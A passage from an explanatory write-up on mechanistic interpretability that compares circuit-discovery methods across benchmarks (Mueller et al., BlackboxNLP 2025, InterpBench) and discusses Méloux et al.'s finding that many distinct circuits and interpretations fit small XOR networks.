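| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

All three columns use the task of choosing between two names. Oddly, exact patching is the best method in GPT-2 small but does worse than random scores at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, so it can miss joint effects. The comparison also includes only one known circuit. Random scores should average 0.5 but scored 0.44 here, so small differences in the known-circuit column mean little.

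Scoring whole heads and feed-forward blocks worked poorly too, partly because the benchmark measures size by counting all of an included component's outgoing connections. Head scores could therefore still be useful, although a head can be important for one connection and irrelevant to the others.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several methods. Another recomputed the scores on different samples of the data and discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Both approaches improved some results on the ordinary models, though the second did worse than existing methods on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best). The paper reports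 no scores on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so it's unclear whether they are also better at finding the right components.

### From built models to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these small models won't work on large ones. That may be too strict, because some failures may come from how the small models were built. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were unusually small, which could explain why ordinary attribution patching did badly. The same method came close to the best on GPT-2 small in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

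Success on built models shows that a method can work when the answer is clear, but the answer is much less clear in trained models. In the InterpBench model for the names task, replacing a component in the circuit typically changes 99% of the answers, while replacing one outside it changes almost none. In GPT-2 small, the average effect is 0.028 for components in the published circuit and 0.009 for the others, and some of the others have larger effects than some components in the circuit. A method that identifies the circuit in the InterpBench model may therefore fail to do so in GPT-2 small.

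Built models also lack much of what makes heads hard to judge. Each has only one task, and the training discourages components outside the circuit from contributing. For later InterpBench models, Gupta and colleagues replaced random sets of these outside components together to prevent backups from forming. A method can therefore do well on all of these models without handling a backup head or a head with several jobs.

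### Can several explanations be right?

Even if one set of components passes every test, another set might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. The network computes the XOR of two bits and has two layers of three neurons each, with no attention heads.

They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly after everything else is deleted. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of the two bits, so 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND. After excluding readings that conflict with what the following neurons do, an average of about 536 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

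Starting from the algorithm didn't help. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Using the same kind of swap test as InterpBench, they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

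Some conflicts between these alternatives don't matter. If eight of the 16 counting heads can each separate the answers, 65,280 of the 65,535 possible groups of heads contain at least one of them, but this only means that the model has spare copies. A conflict is more serious when the same neurons fit two different algorithms, because then the tests can't establish what the neurons do.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies:

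- **A unique explanation may be unnecessary.** An explanation can be useful if it predicts what the model will do or helps to control it. Wu and colleagues gave this answer in 2024 when critics objected that their method might activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- **Stricter tests could rule out more explanations.** One could require an explanation to account for every component, including the ones it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.
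- **Large models may be different.** The networks were tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show why.

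The third condition in InterpBench is a stricter test of this kind. If a circuit must include every component whose replacement changes an answer, and no others, only one circuit qualifies for a given set of inputs. But that circuit would leave out both heads of an OR-like pair. Testing groups of components would reveal the pair, though it wouldn't settle how to describe what the two heads compute.

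For the counting heads, some of this ambiguity is harmless. We could say that a successful head compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s, or that it measures the share of 1s among the counted digits. The two descriptions make the same prediction for every string, because $(n_1 - n_0)/(n_1 + n_0)$ is twice that share minus 1. Choosing one over the other doesn't change the attention scores or logit contributions.
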